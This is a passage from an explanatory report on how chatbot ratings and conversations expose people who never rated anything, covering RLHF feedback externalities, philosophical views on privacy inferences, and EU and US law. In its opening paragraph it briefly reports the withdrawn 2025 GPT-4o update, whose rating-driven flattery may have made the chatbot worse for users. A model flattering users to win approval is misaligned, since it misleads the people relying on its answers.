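The distinction between shared tastes and shared mistakes matters for feedback too. When raters make unrelated mistakes, such as one picking a fluent but wrong answer and another picking a dull one by accident, pooling thousands of ratings averages out the errors and everyone gets a better model. Mistakes that most raters make do not average out. In the model by Bergemann and colleagues, consumers know how the mistake arises and can subtract it, but a company looking at ratings can't easily tell whether flattering answers make people better off or just get more thumbs-ups. In the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, users' ratings may have made the chatbot worse for other users.

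Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, provide a way to measure such effects. They describe a model's behaviour by an impact vector ψ, which records how far its choices lean towards each feature of an answer. Person m's preferences are a list of weights θ_m on the same features. The effect of rater n's participation on person m is

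$$\Gamma_{n,m} = \theta_m^{\top}\left(\psi - \psi_{-n}\right)$$

where ψ_{−n} is the impact of a model trained without n's ratings. For example, suppose that including one rater makes a chatbot lean 0.1 further towards leaving decisions to patients and 0.2 further away from long answers. Someone who puts a weight of 3 on patients' choice and 1 on length gains 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Someone who weights both at 1 loses 0.1. The formula also works for people who have never rated anything, provided someone knows their preferences.

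Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that under ordinary RLHF, giving slightly more weight to a piece of feedback has, on average, no effect on total welfare, because the pieces that would help and those that would harm cancel out. A developer who knew which were which could improve the model by reweighting them. The proof assumes that people's preferences are weighted sums of features. Personalized reward models rely on the same assumption, with mixed success on real raters. The paper's method for reaching the best outcome also requires weights for individual raters, so the developer would have to record who gave which rating, which could make the data more revealing even as the method reduces one externality.

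Because everyone benefits from a better model, people may also give too little feedback. *The Price of Ignorance* (2026) analyses this problem for users who can have their data removed from a trained model. Each user would like to withdraw their data but keep the accuracy that other people's data provides. The paper proposes paying people to leave their data in, the opposite of a tax. In its analysis, people retained about 73% to 75% of their data whether they cared a lot about accuracy or only a little. The paper attributes this to the payments, but those figures alone don't show what people would have done without payment.

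A company may therefore collect too few ratings to make a good model and still learn more about some people than they would accept. Taxing or subsidizing all feedback would correct one problem and worsen the other. Collecting ratings without the surrounding conversation, or removing names and family details from it, would reduce the privacy loss without discouraging people from rating.

### How much do people value other people's privacy?

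The externality would matter less if people took others' privacy into account, because they would demand more for their data. If Dan counted Erin's loss at more than 54% of an equal loss of his own, his price would exceed what the buyer could pay, and the sale would not happen.

Pu and Grossklags (2015), in *Using Conjoint Analysis to Investigate the Value of Interdependent Privacy*, measured this kind of concern by having 400 Americans on Amazon's crowdworking site rank nine versions of an imaginary app. The versions differed in price, in popularity among friends, and in what they collected about the user and the user's friends. The researchers used the rankings to work out how much money people would give up to keep each kind of data private. Half the participants read that data about friends would improve the app, and the other half that it would not.

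| Data protected | Friends' data doesn't improve the app | Friends' data improves the app |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own full profile | $2.31 | $2.04 |
| All friends' full profiles | $1.56 | $0.98 |
| One average friend's full profile | Under $0.03 | Under $0.03 |

Per friend, that is little more than 1% of what people would pay to protect themselves, far below 54%. Pu and Grossklags call users "privacy egoists".

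The evidence for that label is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers inferred the value of one friend's data by dividing the amount for all friends by the number of friends each person reported. Someone who would pay $1.56 to protect 300 acquaintances might pay nearly as much to protect one sister, and the average would miss this. The app cost either nothing or $1.99, so the values above $2 are extrapolations. The team also discarded about half the responses because the rankings made no sense, such as preferring a version that cost more and collected more data. On the other hand, the task drew attention to privacy, which probably raised all the amounts.

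Other evidence is mixed. Pu and Grossklags cite a survey of 199 Facebook users, by Krasnova and colleagues, in which people were often more worried about their friends' data being released than their own. In experiments they also cite, people wanted more money to reveal their data than they would pay to protect it, so a study that asked for a selling price might have found higher values. A follow-up experiment, *Valuating Friends' Privacy*, varied whether the app would collect friends' data anonymously and whether it needed the data to work. Both affected how much people valued their friends' information.

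All these studies concern friends the user can picture. None measured how much people care about strangers who resemble them, and it's hard to see how a rater could consider the newcomer without knowing he exists.

### What changes when feedback is free?

People who rate chatbot replies receive the improved model whether or not they rate, and they don't negotiate a price for their ratings, so they have no payment to weigh against their loss of privacy. Their charging nothing is even weaker evidence of how they value privacy than a low price would be. Paid annotators receive money mainly for their time and skill.

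The economic models also assume that people know, at least on average, what sharing reveals. Many users probably don't realise that a thumbs-up can send the company the whole conversation. Some of the excess sharing may therefore come from ignorance. A clear notice beside the button could reduce that part, but it would not give Dan a reason to consider how his sharing affects Erin.

*Position* (2025) describes an unequal market in which enterprise customers get strong guarantees while people who can't afford a premium subscription must accept training on their chats. The claim about training is too strong for ChatGPT, whose free plan lets users opt out. But according to the paper, Anthropic offers no general way to withdraw feedback once it is sent. A user who later learns what the data can reveal is therefore worse off than a seller in the models, who knows this before deciding whether to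 sell.

The models are a poor fit for people who are mentioned in someone else's messages. Erin controls her own data, and the buyer learns about her only through a correlation. The sister has no data of her own to sell or withhold, and her sibling wrote her diagnosis directly in a message. An intermediary that removed statistical correlations between users would leave that diagnosis in the message.

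Perhaps the most important assumption behind the argument about low prices is that other people's data reduces what yours can add. This holds in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, where the buyer already knows how people's traits are related and each person's data has independent noise. The reverse happens when everyone's data contains the same error, because other people's data then helps correct yours and makes it more informative. It can also happen when a company has to learn from the data how people's traits are related, as a chatbot company does. For example, a list of films reveals little about someone's gender until other viewers have disclosed theirs.

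A low price for someone's data can also mislead because the data may reveal more later. Erin's ratings might expose almost nothing when she gives them but much more after a million other people have given theirs, so she would have had more reason to keep them private than she could have known at the time.

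## Is anyone wronged when a fact about them is inferred from others' feedback?

The sister with Huntington's disease and the 65-year-old newcomer could both object to what the chatbot company has learned, but for different reasons. The sister can say that her sibling passed on something she wanted kept secret. Nobody has told the company what the newcomer thinks about illness in the family, so he can only complain that it drew a conclusion about him.

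The sister's complaint is easier to defend. Munch and Mainz (2023), in *The privacy dependency thesis and self-defense*, consider it obviously wrong to share someone else's protected information, but much less obviously wrong to share facts about oneself that allow inferences about others. Her sibling has a partial excuse, since it is hard to get advice about a relative's illness without describing it. That excuse is weaker for the rating, because a thumbs-up can release the whole conversation for training, and by then the sibling already has the advice. If the sibling didn't know what the button does, the sister could reasonably blame the company that designed it.

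### Identical twins and a genetic test

Philosophers have used identical twins to test whether people should ever keep quiet about themselves for someone else's sake. In Munch and Mainz's *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, Peter buys a DNA test, learns that he is predisposed to a heart disease and announces it on social media. His identical twin, Carl, is furious. Carl took a similar test years ago and told no one, because the result would have revealed Peter's risk too. Both appeal to a right to privacy, which Peter says lets him share facts about himself and Carl says lets him keep others from learning facts about him.

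Munch and Mainz don't decide between the twins. They chose the case because it is unusually favourable to Carl's side, and they argue that even if Carl is right, little follows for other kinds of information. They rely on the philosopher Renée Bolinger's principle that a right can impose a duty on people only if they can in principle find out the facts that determine the duty. What a listener can infer depends on what else the listener knows and how well they reason, and a speaker usually can't know either of these things.

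In their example, Miles tells a friend that his brother has been behaving oddly. He avoids mentioning his brother's health, but the friend has been reading medical journals and works out a great deal about it. If Miles had a duty to prevent such inferences, he would have broken it without any way of knowing. The duty would also silence people needlessly. For example, Peter might hide his result from someone who doesn't know he has a brother. Genetic information is an exception because people generally know that relatives share genes.

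A rater is less able than Miles to foresee the consequences, because the people affected may be strangers. But the argument is a weaker defense of a user who describes a relative to a chatbot, because people consult chatbots about symptoms expecting medical expertise, whereas Miles had no reason to expect it from his friend. The argument would also weaken if companies explained what they infer about other people from each user's data. Munch and Mainz accept that such notices could make a duty workable online, but they think this is a long way off.

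### Could a stranger stop you from rating?

Carissa Véliz takes a much stricter view in *Privacy Is Power* (2020), arguing that no individual has the moral authority to sell their data, because it contains other people's data as well. In the 2023 paper, Munch and Mainz object that this would permit too much self-defence. People may normally use proportionate force against an unjustified threat if nothing milder will stop it. If sharing your own data were such a threat, the people it exposes would sometimes be allowed to hack your computer to prevent it.

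They find this hard to accept in ordinary cases. Suppose a bank offers a borrower a lower interest rate in return for a large amount of personal data. When he defaults, the bank updates its model and, as a result, rejects Tom, who has a similar age, income and neighbourhood. Tom has a reason to wish the borrower had kept his data to himself, but it seems wrong to say Tom would have been justified in breaking into the borrower's email to stop him.

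The small size of his contribution doesn't excuse the borrower. Munch and Mainz cite a case in which 110 people each pour a litre of water into a bath to drown someone, though 100 litres would be enough. No single litre is necessary, but the victim is still permitted to fight back against any of the 110 people. Similarly, a single rating could contribute to a harm even if a company could have made the same prediction without it.

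A better reply for a defender of Véliz is that some duties are too slight to justify force. You may owe it to a friend to turn up for lunch, but the friend can't drag you there. The self-defence argument therefore counts against a strict duty not to share but is compatible with a weak one. Munch and Mainz accept that force could be justified if the disclosure put someone in serious danger, for example by revealing their same-sex preferences in a bigoted society.

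The company is a better candidate than the rater for a strong duty. In their paper on the twins, Munch and Mainz say their argument would not excuse the owner of an anonymised database who released it carelessly, because professionals know how attackers identify people and can guard against it. Similarly, a chatbot company can test what its models predict about people, which a rater cannot do. Munch and Mainz suggest that those who routinely exploit links between people's data may have a duty not to, and that citizens may owe it to one another to regulate the practice. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen also starts from these links in arguing for democratic control of data.

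### Can a conclusion violate privacy?

In 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched Radar, an app that scanned public tweets for signs of distress and alerted the author's followers who had signed up. The charity saw no privacy issue because the tweets were public. Many Twitter users disagreed, and Samaritans withdrew the app nine days after launch. In *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, Rumbold and Wilson (2018) use the episode to introduce their view that an inference can violate privacy even if it is drawn entirely from public information.

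Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, an actress who posts her DNA online to promote medical research, unaware that it reveals a rare disorder she has kept secret. A researcher named Brian works out the diagnosis and tells the newspapers. Annabel never chose to publish her diagnosis, and they argue that people can't give up a right by accident. Someone who leaves the keys in their car, for example, still owns the car. They judge the case by whether other people learn something she meant to keep from them.

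On this view, if Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and deduced her illness from her stories, he would infringe her right merely by working it out. Rumbold and Wilson accept this awkward consequence, but they say the duty applies only if the observer has reason to think the person wants the fact kept private, and lapses if the observer can't help drawing the conclusion. They also distinguish infringing a right from violating it. A detective who infers a suspect's secrets infringes the suspect's privacy, but doesn't violate it if a good enough reason justifies the inference.

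Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposite view, which he calls the Inference Principle. Anyone who has obtained information legitimately may draw any conclusion from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. If a man tells his neighbour about his pickup truck, and the neighbour's model predicts from public data that the man votes Republican, the neighbour hasn't violated the man's right to privacy, because each step was legitimate. Mainz also relies on the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that knowing something about a person can't violate their privacy, and that only the way someone found it out can.

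Mainz applies the principle to people who shared nothing. Suppose Facebook infers a non-user's politics from their friends' posts. He points out that everyone makes such guesses about friends of friends, and a theory that condemned all these guesses would drastically change ordinary morality. The company may still do wrong by using the guess to manipulate a voter. Mainz leaves aside a challenge from Lauritz Munch, who sees no privacy-related moral difference between learning a fact with an X-ray device and learning it by statistics. If Munch is right, it matters less that Facebook inferred the non-user's politics without observing them directly.

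Skopek's *Untangling Privacy* offers a way to keep part of each view by separating privacy losses from privacy violations. A loss depends on the outcome, which Skopek discusses in terms of access, the quality of the evidence and truth, while a violation depends on how the information was obtained. On this view the newcomer could lose privacy without suffering a violation, because nobody took anything from him. In one of Skopek's cases, a landlord screens out applicants using a proxy for religion. The applicants could still complain of discrimination, but Skopek thinks people often misdiagnose such cases as privacy violations.

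The disagreement between these views depends heavily on whether a series of harmless steps can add up to a wrong. Skopek also mentions police who discover someone's sexual orientation by piecing together their public movements. Anyone who thinks this violates the person's privacy, even though each sighting was lawful, has a reason to reject the Inference Principle.

### Group secrets and group patterns

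The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that groups may have privacy rights of their own. In Munch and Mainz's summary, a group's privacy, and perhaps its right to privacy, can be more than the privacy of its individual members. Floridi compares data analysis to fishing for sardines. The net is meant for the shoal, so protection should focus on the shoal rather than on each fish separately. The comparison fits preference data, where a company often cares less about any one rater than about what people of a certain kind like.

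*Two Concepts of Group Privacy* (2020), by Michele Loi and Markus Christen, distinguishes two meanings of group privacy. The first concerns secrets that a group's members share and outsiders don't know, such as what a support group discusses in its meetings. The second concerns what outsiders may infer about people from a feature those people share. A member who pastes the support group's messages into a chatbot betrays a shared secret, much as the user betrayed the sister's. A pattern in thousands of ratings is different, because the group's members may not know it exists.

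A group right to privacy is easier to defend for shared secrets than for inferences, because members have agreed to keep those secrets. With inferences, it is often unclear who could hold the right or waive it.

### The norms of a conversation

Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, whether a flow of information violates privacy depends on the norms of the setting it came from. Those norms cover the kind of information, whom it describes, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. A patient describes symptoms to a doctor on the understanding that the doctor won't tell the patient's employer. If the doctor does, that violates the patient's privacy even if the facts are trivial.

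Under this theory, the sister's complaint is that the rating sent her diagnosis to a new recipient for a new purpose. She told her sibling about it on the condition that it be kept from their brother, and probably with no thought of a technology company. Asking a doctor the same question might have been acceptable, because doctors are bound to keep confidences.

Inferences fit the theory less neatly because nobody sends the company the inferred fact. One could ask whether people gave their ratings on terms that allow predictions about others, or treat the prediction as a new flow of information from the company to whoever sees it. Either way, applying the theory requires settled norms about chatbots, which may not exist yet.

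### Predicting a fellow believer's views

Suppose 300 members of a small church that forbids marriage to outsiders have rated chatbot answers on the subject, and 240 preferred an answer that encouraged such a marriage. Ruth, another member, has mentioned the church's services in her chats but has never rated a reply or asked about marriage. The company's model estimates an 80% chance that she approves of marriage to outsiders. She does approve, but she has told nobody because her family would cut her off.

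Under Mainz's Inference Principle, the prediction does not violate Ruth's privacy if the company obtained the ratings and her remarks legitimately. That condition may be hard to meet. Some ratings could come with conversations from users who had opted out of training and didn't realise that a thumbs-up would override their opt-out. The principle doesn't cover conclusions drawn from illegitimately obtained data, so the company couldn't use it as a defence in that case.

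Under Skopek's distinction, Ruth may not have lost any privacy, since an 80% chance is still a guess. The same guess would be wrong about a member who supports the ban, and that member's natural complaint would be that the company misrepresented them.

Rumbold and Wilson would have more sympathy for Ruth. They discuss a photograph of an Orthodox Jewish woman with her hair down, which seems harmless to a villager who knows nothing of her customs. They argue that people should consider whether someone might belong to a minority with its own norms. A company that uses Ruth's religion to predict her views had reason to consider her church's rules. But their account is mainly about people's control over how they present themselves to others. If no person ever sees the prediction, Ruth has kept most of that control. She could lose it if her mother borrowed her tablet, asked the chatbot about a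 cousin's engagement and got an answer tailored to Ruth.

A different objection is that religion is the wrong kind of reason for a belief about Ruth. Schneider (2024), in *Analogous Wrongs*, models privacy violations on discrimination and argues that the wrong lies in beliefs that rest on illicit reasons. If religion is one of those reasons, the prediction could wrong Ruth even though it is true and nobody acts on it. But a defender of this account would need to explain why it is acceptable for a chatbot to suggest a recipe without pork to a user who mentions their mosque. Schneider also warns that using privacy to prevent discrimination can further burden the people most at risk of discrimination.

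For Floridi, the church might have a complaint even if the company only published the 80% figure and predicted nothing about Ruth. In Loi and Christen's terms, the figure is an inference and not a shared secret, because the members never agreed to hide their opinions from outsiders and may not know one another's. A group right could also work against Ruth. If the church's leaders controlled it, they could suppress evidence that most of the members who answered disagree with them, but Ruth might be relieved to learn that she isn't alone.

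Under contextual integrity, it matters what the 300 raters thought they were doing. They may have expected their choices to improve the chatbot's answers, and a prediction that helps it answer Ruth arguably fits that purpose, but selling the prediction to a dating site or letting her family see it does not.

On any of these views, we can condemn the company for exposing Ruth to her family, because even Mainz allows that using an inference can be wrong. The views differ mainly on whether a prediction wrongs her if it stays inside the system. The case that it does is weaker, though she still has a strong interest in the company not keeping a record that could leak.

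### What ChatGPT users find acceptable

Contextual integrity depends on what people expect, which researchers can measure. Tran, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Each read 30 short scenarios in which someone shared the participant's ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate and concerning the sharing was. The scenarios varied in seven ways, including who received the data, why, and whether the user had agreed.

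In the baseline scenario, a US hospital received the conversations to improve users' experience with AI. The user had consented in advance, and the data had been anonymised and personal details removed. In the researchers' model, this scenario scored 41 out of 100 for appropriateness and 62 for concern. The table shows how the scores changed when one safeguard was missing.

| Change from the baseline | Appropriateness | Concern |
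|---|---|---|
| User neither asked nor told | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| User told but not asked | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Personal details left in | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| Data not anonymised | −1.4 | +1.1 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details matter to people. But the effects are small, and participants disliked the sharing even with every safeguard in place. The difference between telling users about the sharing and asking for their consent was small enough to be due to chance, so the survey gives better support for notice than for consent.

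Neither the recipient (a hospital, an insurer or a technology company) nor the purpose (research or advertising) made a detectable difference. This is surprising if privacy depends on context, but the estimates for recipients and purposes were less precise than those for the safeguards. An effect of two points, about the same as the effect of leaving in personal details, could easily have gone undetected. Each scenario also had seven details, and participants may have paid little attention to some of them.

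All the scenarios concerned the participant's own chats, so the survey is only indirect evidence about the sister or Ruth. Sharing conversations about social life and relationships, which are likely to mention other people, lowered appropriateness ratings by 1.5 points. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Using the data to predict human behaviour was rated about as appropriate as using it to improve the service, but the scenario didn't say whose behaviour would be predicted.

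The participants considered their chats more sensitive than their religious views, and only 28 of the 300 said they discussed religion with ChatGPT. A company that relied on the average American's expectations could therefore badly underestimate how much a prediction about religion might harm someone like Ruth.

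## What does the law require for people described or inferred?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects anyone whose personal data an organisation uses, whether or not that person is a customer. The sister with Huntington's disease can therefore have rights against the chatbot company even if she has never opened its app. The 65-year-old newcomer gains rights over a prediction about him only once the company connects it with him. American law gives the sister much less protection.

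### Whose data is a rating?

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered what "relating to" means. Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed the same exam four times and asked to see his script. The accountants' institute refused, arguing that the script contained no personal data.

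The court sided with Nowak. Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. An examiner's comments assess the candidate, exist to record that assessment and can affect the candidate's career, so they are the candidate's personal data as well as the examiner's. The court also said, as a general point, that the same information can be personal data for several people at once.

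By this reasoning, the prompt about Huntington's disease is both the user's data and the sister's, provided she is identifiable. Her claim probably covers the prompt and any answer that repeats her details, but not the user's choice of answer B. The user was judging advice, the company collected the choice to train a model, and it hardly affects her. If a user asked whether a named colleague was incompetent and preferred a "yes" answer, the choice would be much more like an examiner's comment, and the colleague could reasonably claim it as their data.

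The CJEU's *EDPS v SRB* (2025) makes it easier to establish that feedback relates to the rater. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the EU's Single Resolution Board collected comments from former shareholders and creditors and sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte under codes instead of names. The court held that personal opinions are so closely linked to their authors that a regulator needn't examine their content, purpose or effect to establish the link. If a click on answer B counts as an opinion, it is the rater's personal data as long as someone can identify the rater.

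The same ruling limits what a company gains by removing names. Coded data may not be personal data for a recipient, such as Deloitte, that has no realistic way to identify the people behind it. But the duty to inform people falls on whoever collected the data, and the court assesses it from the collector's position at the time of collection. A chatbot company that detaches a conversation from the account before training still knew whose account it was when it collected the user's thumbs-up.

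It is less certain that the company could identify the sister at that moment. "My sister" plus the account holder's full name may be enough to find her, and the court repeated in *Nowak* that no one person needs to hold all the identifying details. If the user has a common name and several sisters, she may be legally anonymous.

### When does one person's data reveal another's secret?

The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveals sensitive facts about someone, such as their health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Organisations may not use such data unless a specific exception applies. The sister's diagnosis is clearly health data, but her brother's risk of up to about 50% is harder to classify because nobody wrote it down.

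In 2022 the CJEU ruled on a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, which an ethics commission published online. The declarations named the official's spouse or partner. A reader can often deduce both people's sexual orientation from that name, even though the name isn't sensitive in itself. The judges held that publishing data from which people can deduce a sensitive fact counts as using sensitive data, because the extra protection would otherwise be easy to get around. On that reasoning, a diagnosis that implies a risk for an identifiable brother is also health data about him.

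The court accepted that fighting corruption was a good reason to collect information about officials, but found that publishing the names of their partners and close relatives, who had not chosen public life, went further than necessary. The commission could have written "spouse" or "partner" instead of the names and listed the relevant interests. A chatbot company could similarly replace names before training, although the diagnosis would remain in the data.

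Two later CJEU rulings extend the protection. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the court held that the ban applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct. It added that if a company collects data in one block and can't separate the items, a single sensitive item brings the whole block under the ban. A thumbs-up that sends in an entire conversation could produce such a block. In a 2024 case about a German online pharmacy, the court treated orders for non-prescription medicines as health data even though the buyer was only probably the patient. It also recognised that an order can reveal the health of someone else, such as a family member the customer mentions.

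None of these cases involved a prediction based on strangers' choices. The closest example in this report is Ruth, the church member whom a model gives an 80% chance of approving of marriage to outsiders. If the company stores that estimate under her account, the rulings on accuracy and probability suggest that it is data about her religious beliefs. But a request for a recipe without pork is also a clue to a person's likely religion, and if every such clue counted as sensitive data, companies could hardly process any conversation without a legal exception. The court has not yet decided which clues count in chatbot conversations.

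### Alice and Bob agree, but Carol doesn't

Consent is one of the legal grounds for using personal data, but people can consent only to the use of their own data. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Hoboken and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an email provider that analyses messages for targeted marketing. Two users, Alice and Bob, have agreed to this analysis. When Alice emails Bob many details about Carol, the provider learns a great deal about Carol without her consent.

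The European Parliament had commissioned the study to assess a proposed ePrivacy Regulation, which would have set new rules for emails, messages and other communications. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues recommended requiring consent from everyone taking part in a communication. That would not have required Carol's consent, since she neither sent nor received the email. For people like her, they supported a clause from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator. It would have prohibited processing based on users' consent from harming the rights of other people whose data the communication contains.

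They anticipated the use of private messages for machine learning. A provider might think it could train a translation system on people's emails without consent if it anonymised the emails. They doubted that anyone could do so properly, because emails so often contain information about identifiable people.

The proposal never became law. The European Commission presented it in January 2017 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The GDPR still protects Carol, whether or not she took part in the conversation. Alice and Bob's consent does not give the provider a legal ground for using Carol's data, so the provider needs a different one.

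### Legitimate interests and their limits

AI developers usually rely on "legitimate interests", a legal ground for using personal data that doesn't require consent. A developer must have a lawful and specific purpose, must need the data for it, and must check that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. Improving a chatbot can meet the first requirement. The need for the data is harder to show if the developer could get much the same improvement from the rating alone, or from a conversation without the family details.

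In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, applied this test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. The Board gave considerable weight to what people can reasonably expect, and said that publishing a privacy notice alone doesn't make a use of data expected. A user who has read the notice might foresee that a thumbs-up shares the conversation, but their sister could hardly foresee it. The Board suggested safeguards that could tip the balance in a developer's favour, including letting people opt out without giving a reason.

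Under the opinion, regulators can treat a finished model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Developers can support a claim of anonymity by testing the model against attacks such as membership inference. Nobody has measured how much a tuned model retains about one person from several users' conversations, so a developer would struggle to show that the risk to Carol is insignificant without measuring this itself.

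A developer that gets someone's data from another person must also inform the person the data describes, normally within a month. The GDPR has exceptions, for example if the person already knows, or if informing them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A developer that relies on the last exception must protect people in other ways, such as by publishing the information. A company with millions of rated chats will almost certainly rely on it, and a general notice on its website is unlikely to reach the sister.

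Notifying people individually could itself cause harm. To contact the sister, the company would first have to work out who she is, which would make her less anonymous. A letter to her brother about his genetic risk would reveal the secret she asked her sibling to keep. The same conflict arises if he asks for a copy of his data, although under the GDPR, his right to a copy must not harm the rights of others.

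Anyone can object to a use of their data that rests on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. To object, the sister would have to know that the conversation exists and describe it in enough detail for the company to find it. If training has already finished, her objection can't keep the conversation out of that version of the model.

Legitimate interests alone do not justify using her diagnosis, because it is health data. The company also needs one of the exceptions for sensitive data, such as her explicit consent or her own decision to make the diagnosis public, and it has neither of these. On a strict reading, training on the conversation is unlawful if she is identifiable. The Board left sensitive data out of its opinion.

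### A German court's way around the problem

In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected a consumer organisation's request to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court had to decide how to treat sensitive facts about people who were only mentioned in those posts. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, and noted that Meta removed some direct identifiers and that users could object or make their posts private.

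The ban on using sensitive data has an exception for facts that users have made public about themselves. The exception does not cover a user's post about a friend's illness. For such cases, the court held that the ban takes effect only when the person described asks Meta to remove the information. It took this idea from CJEU case law on search engines, which can't check every web page in advance and must act when someone complains.

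The argument is less convincing for rated chats. The sister has no way to find a private conversation, whereas a friend can come across a public post. A chatbot company also collects the conversation through its own feedback button and could leave out most of it, while a search engine points to pages that others have published. The Cologne decision carries less weight than a full judgment because it followed a brief review in urgent proceedings. Nobody could appeal it, but other courts are free to disagree.

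### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon settle some of these questions by changing the law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other laws. In April 2026 the member states still opposed writing AI training into the GDPR as a legitimate interest, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. They had changed their minds by 21 October, when the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their agreed position.

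The table compares the present rules with the Commission's and the Council's proposals. Its source for the Commission's version is the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Its sources for the Council's version are KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026).

| Subject | GDPR now | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
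|---|---|---|---|
| Coded data, with names replaced | Personal for anyone who can realistically identify the people | Not personal for a company that lacks the means to identify them | Definition unchanged, with new rules on how to code data |
| Ordinary personal data in AI training | Developers rely on legitimate interests, but critics dispute this | The law would name legitimate interests as a ground | The same, in a new Article 88bis |
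| Sensitive data in AI training | Needs an existing exception | New exception with safeguards | Allowed with new safeguards |

The last row matters most to the sister. Under the Commission's version, a developer would have to try to avoid collecting sensitive data and would have to remove any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could leave the data in but would have to prevent the model from disclosing it. The sister would lose her strongest argument, that the company has no exception to rely on, and her protection would depend on how well those safeguards worked.

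Critics and supporters disagree about how much Article 88bis would change for ordinary data. According to noyb's *AI*, an October 2026 statement by an Austrian privacy campaign group, it would automatically make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful, including data about people who were never an AI company's customers. KIberblick points out that developers already rely on legitimate interests and that the article would mainly remove the legal doubt. The word "automatically" is accurate only if companies would no longer have to weigh their interests against other people's. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the existing GDPR article on legal grounds would remain the basis and that the right to object would also remain, which suggests that companies would still have to do some weighing.

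Noyb's claim that the promised safeguards add little is better supported. The Council's text refers to the right to object, which people already have. That right helps someone who knows that a company holds their data, but a person mentioned in a private chat usually doesn't know.

None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to Rudl. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 and can negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission only after that.

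### What privacy policies say about bystanders

Doorbell cameras present a similar problem, because they record neighbours and visitors who never agreed to the manufacturer's terms. Liu, Acs and Biczók (2025), in *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes*, examined the privacy policies of 20 brands of video doorbells and home cameras. They checked, among other things, whether each policy mentioned non-users and gave them a way to learn about the recording and object to it. Some manufacturers acknowledged bystanders, but only in disclaimers that left the camera's owner responsible for them. An earlier study they cite found that only 2 of 17 smart home device makers mentioned bystanders.

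Amazon's Ring goes further and defines the owner as the "controller", the party the GDPR holds responsible for deciding how to use the data. Ring describes itself as only a processor acting on the owner's behalf. Owners can be liable. In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), a British court found that a man's Ring cameras had unjustifiably invaded his neighbour's privacy, partly because they could pick up sound from 20 metres away.

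A chatbot company would have trouble shifting responsibility for training in this way. The user decides to ask about the sister, but the company decides to train on the conversation, so it is the controller for that use. The GDPR's exemption for purely personal and household activities probably covers someone seeking advice about a relative, but it doesn't extend to the company providing the service. Any legal complaint by the sister is therefore likely to be against the company, even if she holds her sibling morally responsible.

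### American law on inferences

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and state laws differ widely. California's Consumer Privacy Act protects "consumers", a term that covers every California resident, including people who have never dealt with the company handling their data. The Act's definition of personal information expressly includes inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or attitudes.

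In a 2022 opinion, California's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see such inferences even if the business generated them itself or drew them from public sources. The business doesn't have to reveal an algorithm that is a trade secret. A Californian newcomer could therefore ask what the chatbot company has inferred about his preferences, if it has put the inference in a profile linked to him.

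The California act gives people a right to see the information a business collected *about* them, but a right to delete only what it collected *from* them. An inference from strangers' ratings did not come from the newcomer, and the diagnosis did not come from the sister. Both might be able to find out what the company holds and still have no right to make the company delete it.

Some states have stricter rules for sensitive inferences. Colorado generally requires consent before a business uses an inference about someone's health, religion or sexual orientation. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company derives from other data, including by machine learning. The state's attorney general gives the example of a retailer that assigns pregnancy scores to shoppers, as Target reportedly did. These laws apply to the prediction itself, so they can protect someone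 whose own data looked harmless.

### Lawsuits by people on the other end

People recorded by someone else's AI tool have sued under wiretapping laws that long predate chatbots. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, filed in a federal court in California in August 2025, the plaintiff had no Otter account but took part in a video meeting where another participant used the company's AI notetaker. His complaint alleges that Otter recorded him without permission and used such conversations to train its speech recognition. It also alleges that Otter leaves account holders to obtain everyone else's consent, much as the camera makers do.

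In a related case, *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies such as Verizon alleged that Google's AI had monitored their calls to assist the customer service agents. Google argued that it was only a tool of those companies. In an early ruling in February 2025, the judge let the case proceed because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its AI models. On that theory, callers don't have to prove that Google actually used their words for training.

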